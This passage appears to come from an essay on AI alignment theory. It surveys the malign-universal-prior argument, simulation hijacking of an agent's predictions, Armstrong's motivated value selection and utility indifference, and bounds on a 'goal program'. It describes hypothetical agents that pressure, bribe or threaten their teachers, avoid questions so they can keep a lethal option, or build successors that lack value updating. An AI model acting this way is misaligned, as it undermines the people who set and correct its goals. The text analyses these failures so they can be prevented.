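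On this view, the second and third premises hold but the fourth is false, since people who see the agent trying to manipulate them can refuse to reward it. But being able to predict the agent doesn't guarantee that they will refuse. In Slepnev's number game, the player who could predict the other got 1 dollar, and the one who could only commit got 9. The people in the goal program are the predictors, so if the agent commits to A, giving in might be their best option. They would need a firm policy of never relaxing the standard in response to the agent's insistence. An agent that expects them to keep to that policy gains nothing by insisting.

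The participant who drew the distinction also thought that designers shouldn't over-engineer the people's world, whose purpose is philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do. The designers should concentrate on safeguards that keep the research healthy. The policy of not giving in would then be up to the people themselves.

### The owners of a simulation

To learn about its goal program by watching living people, the agent needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it starts with. One candidate is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a weight of 2^−k to every k-bit program that could have produced the agent's observations. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much, however long either takes to run. A participant in the same discussion worried that an agent with this prior would conclude that it lives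 in a simulation, perhaps one whose owner has "perverse motives", and would misread everything it saw. Somebody suggested that the agent could ask the hypothetical person which prior to use, but the agent needs a prior to estimate the answer.

Christiano later developed the worry into an argument that outsiders could manipulate the universal prior, which Mark Xu sets out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some very short programs simulate simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions, and that data read out of their own universe in some simple way serves as a prediction there. They could supply correct predictions until a decision they cared about, then change them. Xu guesses that such a universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. Any program that fits the circumstances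 of an important decision needs about a million bytes, so specifying the other universe adds little to the program's length.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because nobody has to write the cheating into the program. Its inhabitants think of it themselves. Their simulations would take computing power they could use for other things, which might deter them, but some universes may have plenty. A prior that penalises long running times would reduce their influence, since they need a long time to evolve and take control of their universe. Leake and Persson's search for the file includes such a penalty, but Xu warns that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate.

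Kosoy, in a review posted under Xu's essay, argued that the danger extends beyond this prior to any agent that prefers simple explanations, can reason well about which civilisations are likely to exist, and frames its hypotheses as predictions of its own observations. Such an agent has to explain why it sees the world from its particular point of view. Being in a simulation is a simple explanation, because simulators would focus on an agent that makes important decisions. A critic suggested that an AI could stop and ask for help whenever such an argument conflicted with its ordinary motives. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act, and that if its designers allowed some margin, the simulation hypothesis would overwhelm it. She thinks a robust defence probably requires an agent that doesn't treat its own point of view as special.

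In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) says he used to think that if the universal prior gives serious weight to simulations, people should too, so there is no attack. He now accepts that an agent using the prior makes a mistake that people don't make. The agent doesn't expect to be running on a computer, and its surprise at finding itself inside a robot can push it towards strange hypotheses. Wyeth also quotes a reply by Wei Dai, who imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of a planet. A program that picks out one of the simulations needs laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer to the right place, just like a program that picks out the real planet. If the two programs are about equally long, the simulations together outweigh the real planet.

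Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". For the prior to be malign, the other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enormous computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, and might have to coordinate with rivals who want the same. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against this scenario, though Wyeth admits that the worry could fade very slowly.

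An agent can't always rely on experience to correct a bad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that learns from rewards and uses a universal prior. AIXI doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias of its prior, and with some versions of the prior it malfunctions seriously. One such prior makes all actions equally good to an AIXI with a finite lifetime. Extra exploration or optimism can help an agent that sees rewards, but not one with a goal program.

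*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes the same point without the universal prior. People ask an honest forecasting machine whether their president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with an alien neighbour. An ordinary forecast would be yes. But the machine concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little computing power, built by beings who prefer the aliens and will show it an approving president only if it recommends surrender. So it recommends surrender. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability instead of an expected value. Suppose the machine puts the probability that it is in a simulation at 0.99, but a wrong decision does one unit of harm in the simulation and a million in the real world. The expected harm is then 0.99 units from the simulation and 10,000 from the real world,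 so the machine should advise people as if the world were real.

This machine predicts what somebody will observe, which the owners of a simulation can control. A goal program offers some protection because its output is a mathematical fact, the same inside a simulation as outside, so the owners can't raise C's score by rewarding the agent for choosing C. They can still mislead the agent about the score by showing it invented people who approve of C. They may also gain some influence over the goal if its definition relies on a universal prior to find the modelled person. Xu mentions Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. Few decisions would attract more interference, so the result might well reflect the values of beings in another universe.

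### An agent that steers its teachers

An agent that learns its values from living people can influence them in a more ordinary way. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is unsure whether to value cakes or deaths, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can also ask its programmers which value is right.

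If the agent doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is only 0.5. If it asks without knowing what they will say, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, as long as it judges each future action by the values it will have learned by then. So it asks. A badly designed agent judges those actions by its present, divided values and expects only 1 from asking, so it doesn't ask.

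Even the better design fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the programmers will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and kills three people. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have tried hard to get the question answered. Armstrong lists ways an agent could get the answers it wants, such as choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, using leading questions, and bribing or threatening them.

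The agent can profit here because it can predict how its values will change without already having changed them. Armstrong proposes a law against this, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. If C(u) means that u is the correct utility function, then for every u, every action a and every fact h,

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h).

An action may change the agent's probabilities, but the agent must not be able to predict the direction. This law has to hold for each fact h because some statements mix facts with values. Suppose the agent thinks cake and one alternative are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one, and it will learn which is which before it acts. It expects a value of 1.5. If it is also told that the right option is the hard one, which mixes fact and value, it expects only 1, so it would rather not be told. Yet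 its probability for cake is one half on average either way, so a law about averages alone would not rule this out. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that obeys the full law, which he suspects may be too strong to be useful.

A goal program removes much of this incentive. If the agent bribes a living person to approve of C, the person's answer changes but the program's output doesn't, so the agent has only made its own evidence less reliable. The incentive returns if the definition refers to what people will say in the agent's future, as Christiano's newer version does.

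Armstrong's second construction, indifference, compensates the agent for changes in its values. The agent maximises u until a signal tells it to maximise v instead. The signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good, which gives the agent a definite alternative to compare with. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the signal is blocked),

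leaving out constants from earlier switches. Suppose u is the strict standard, from which the agent expects 80, and v is a lenient one, from which it expects 100. After the switch it expects 100 − 100 + 80 = 80. If v were so harsh that the agent expected only 30, it would get 30 − 30 + 80 = 80. It therefore gains nothing by causing the switch, preventing it, or tampering with v beforehand. Armstrong proves that it acts as a pure maximiser of u before the switch and of v afterwards.

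This agent doesn't resist correction, but it also has no incentive to learn. Before the switch, it will give up anything it will later value for a tiny gain in u. It may also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it.

The people in a goal program could borrow the idea by adjusting whatever standard they choose, so that the agent always expects 80 from its best action. Insisting on A would then bring the agent 80 instead of 100. But C under the strict standard also brings 80, so the agent would have no reason to prefer C.

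### What a sound bound would block

A sound bound limits how much the agent can gain by influencing the people in the program. If no standard they might choose can return more than 100, insisting on A can score at most 20 points more than C's expected 80. The bound can't rule out the manipulation, because it also has to cover the output of people who give in.

The cautious rule helps more. If the analysis can't determine whether the people would give in, it can only place A's score between 50 and 100. B's guaranteed minimum is still 60 if the people never grade it below the original range, so the agent takes B. But if the analysis proves that they would give in, A's guaranteed minimum becomes 100 and the cautious agent takes A. Soundness doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, because it only rules out false conclusions about the output, and the program would in fact return 100.

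Bounds protect the agent better than estimates do against the owners of a simulation. The analysis of B's loop uses only the program's text, without a prior, so its minimum of 60 holds in every universe, whatever evidence anyone invents. Invented evidence could change the estimate of 0.8 for C. The agent still depends on its observations, however, to recognise which physical action counts as B.
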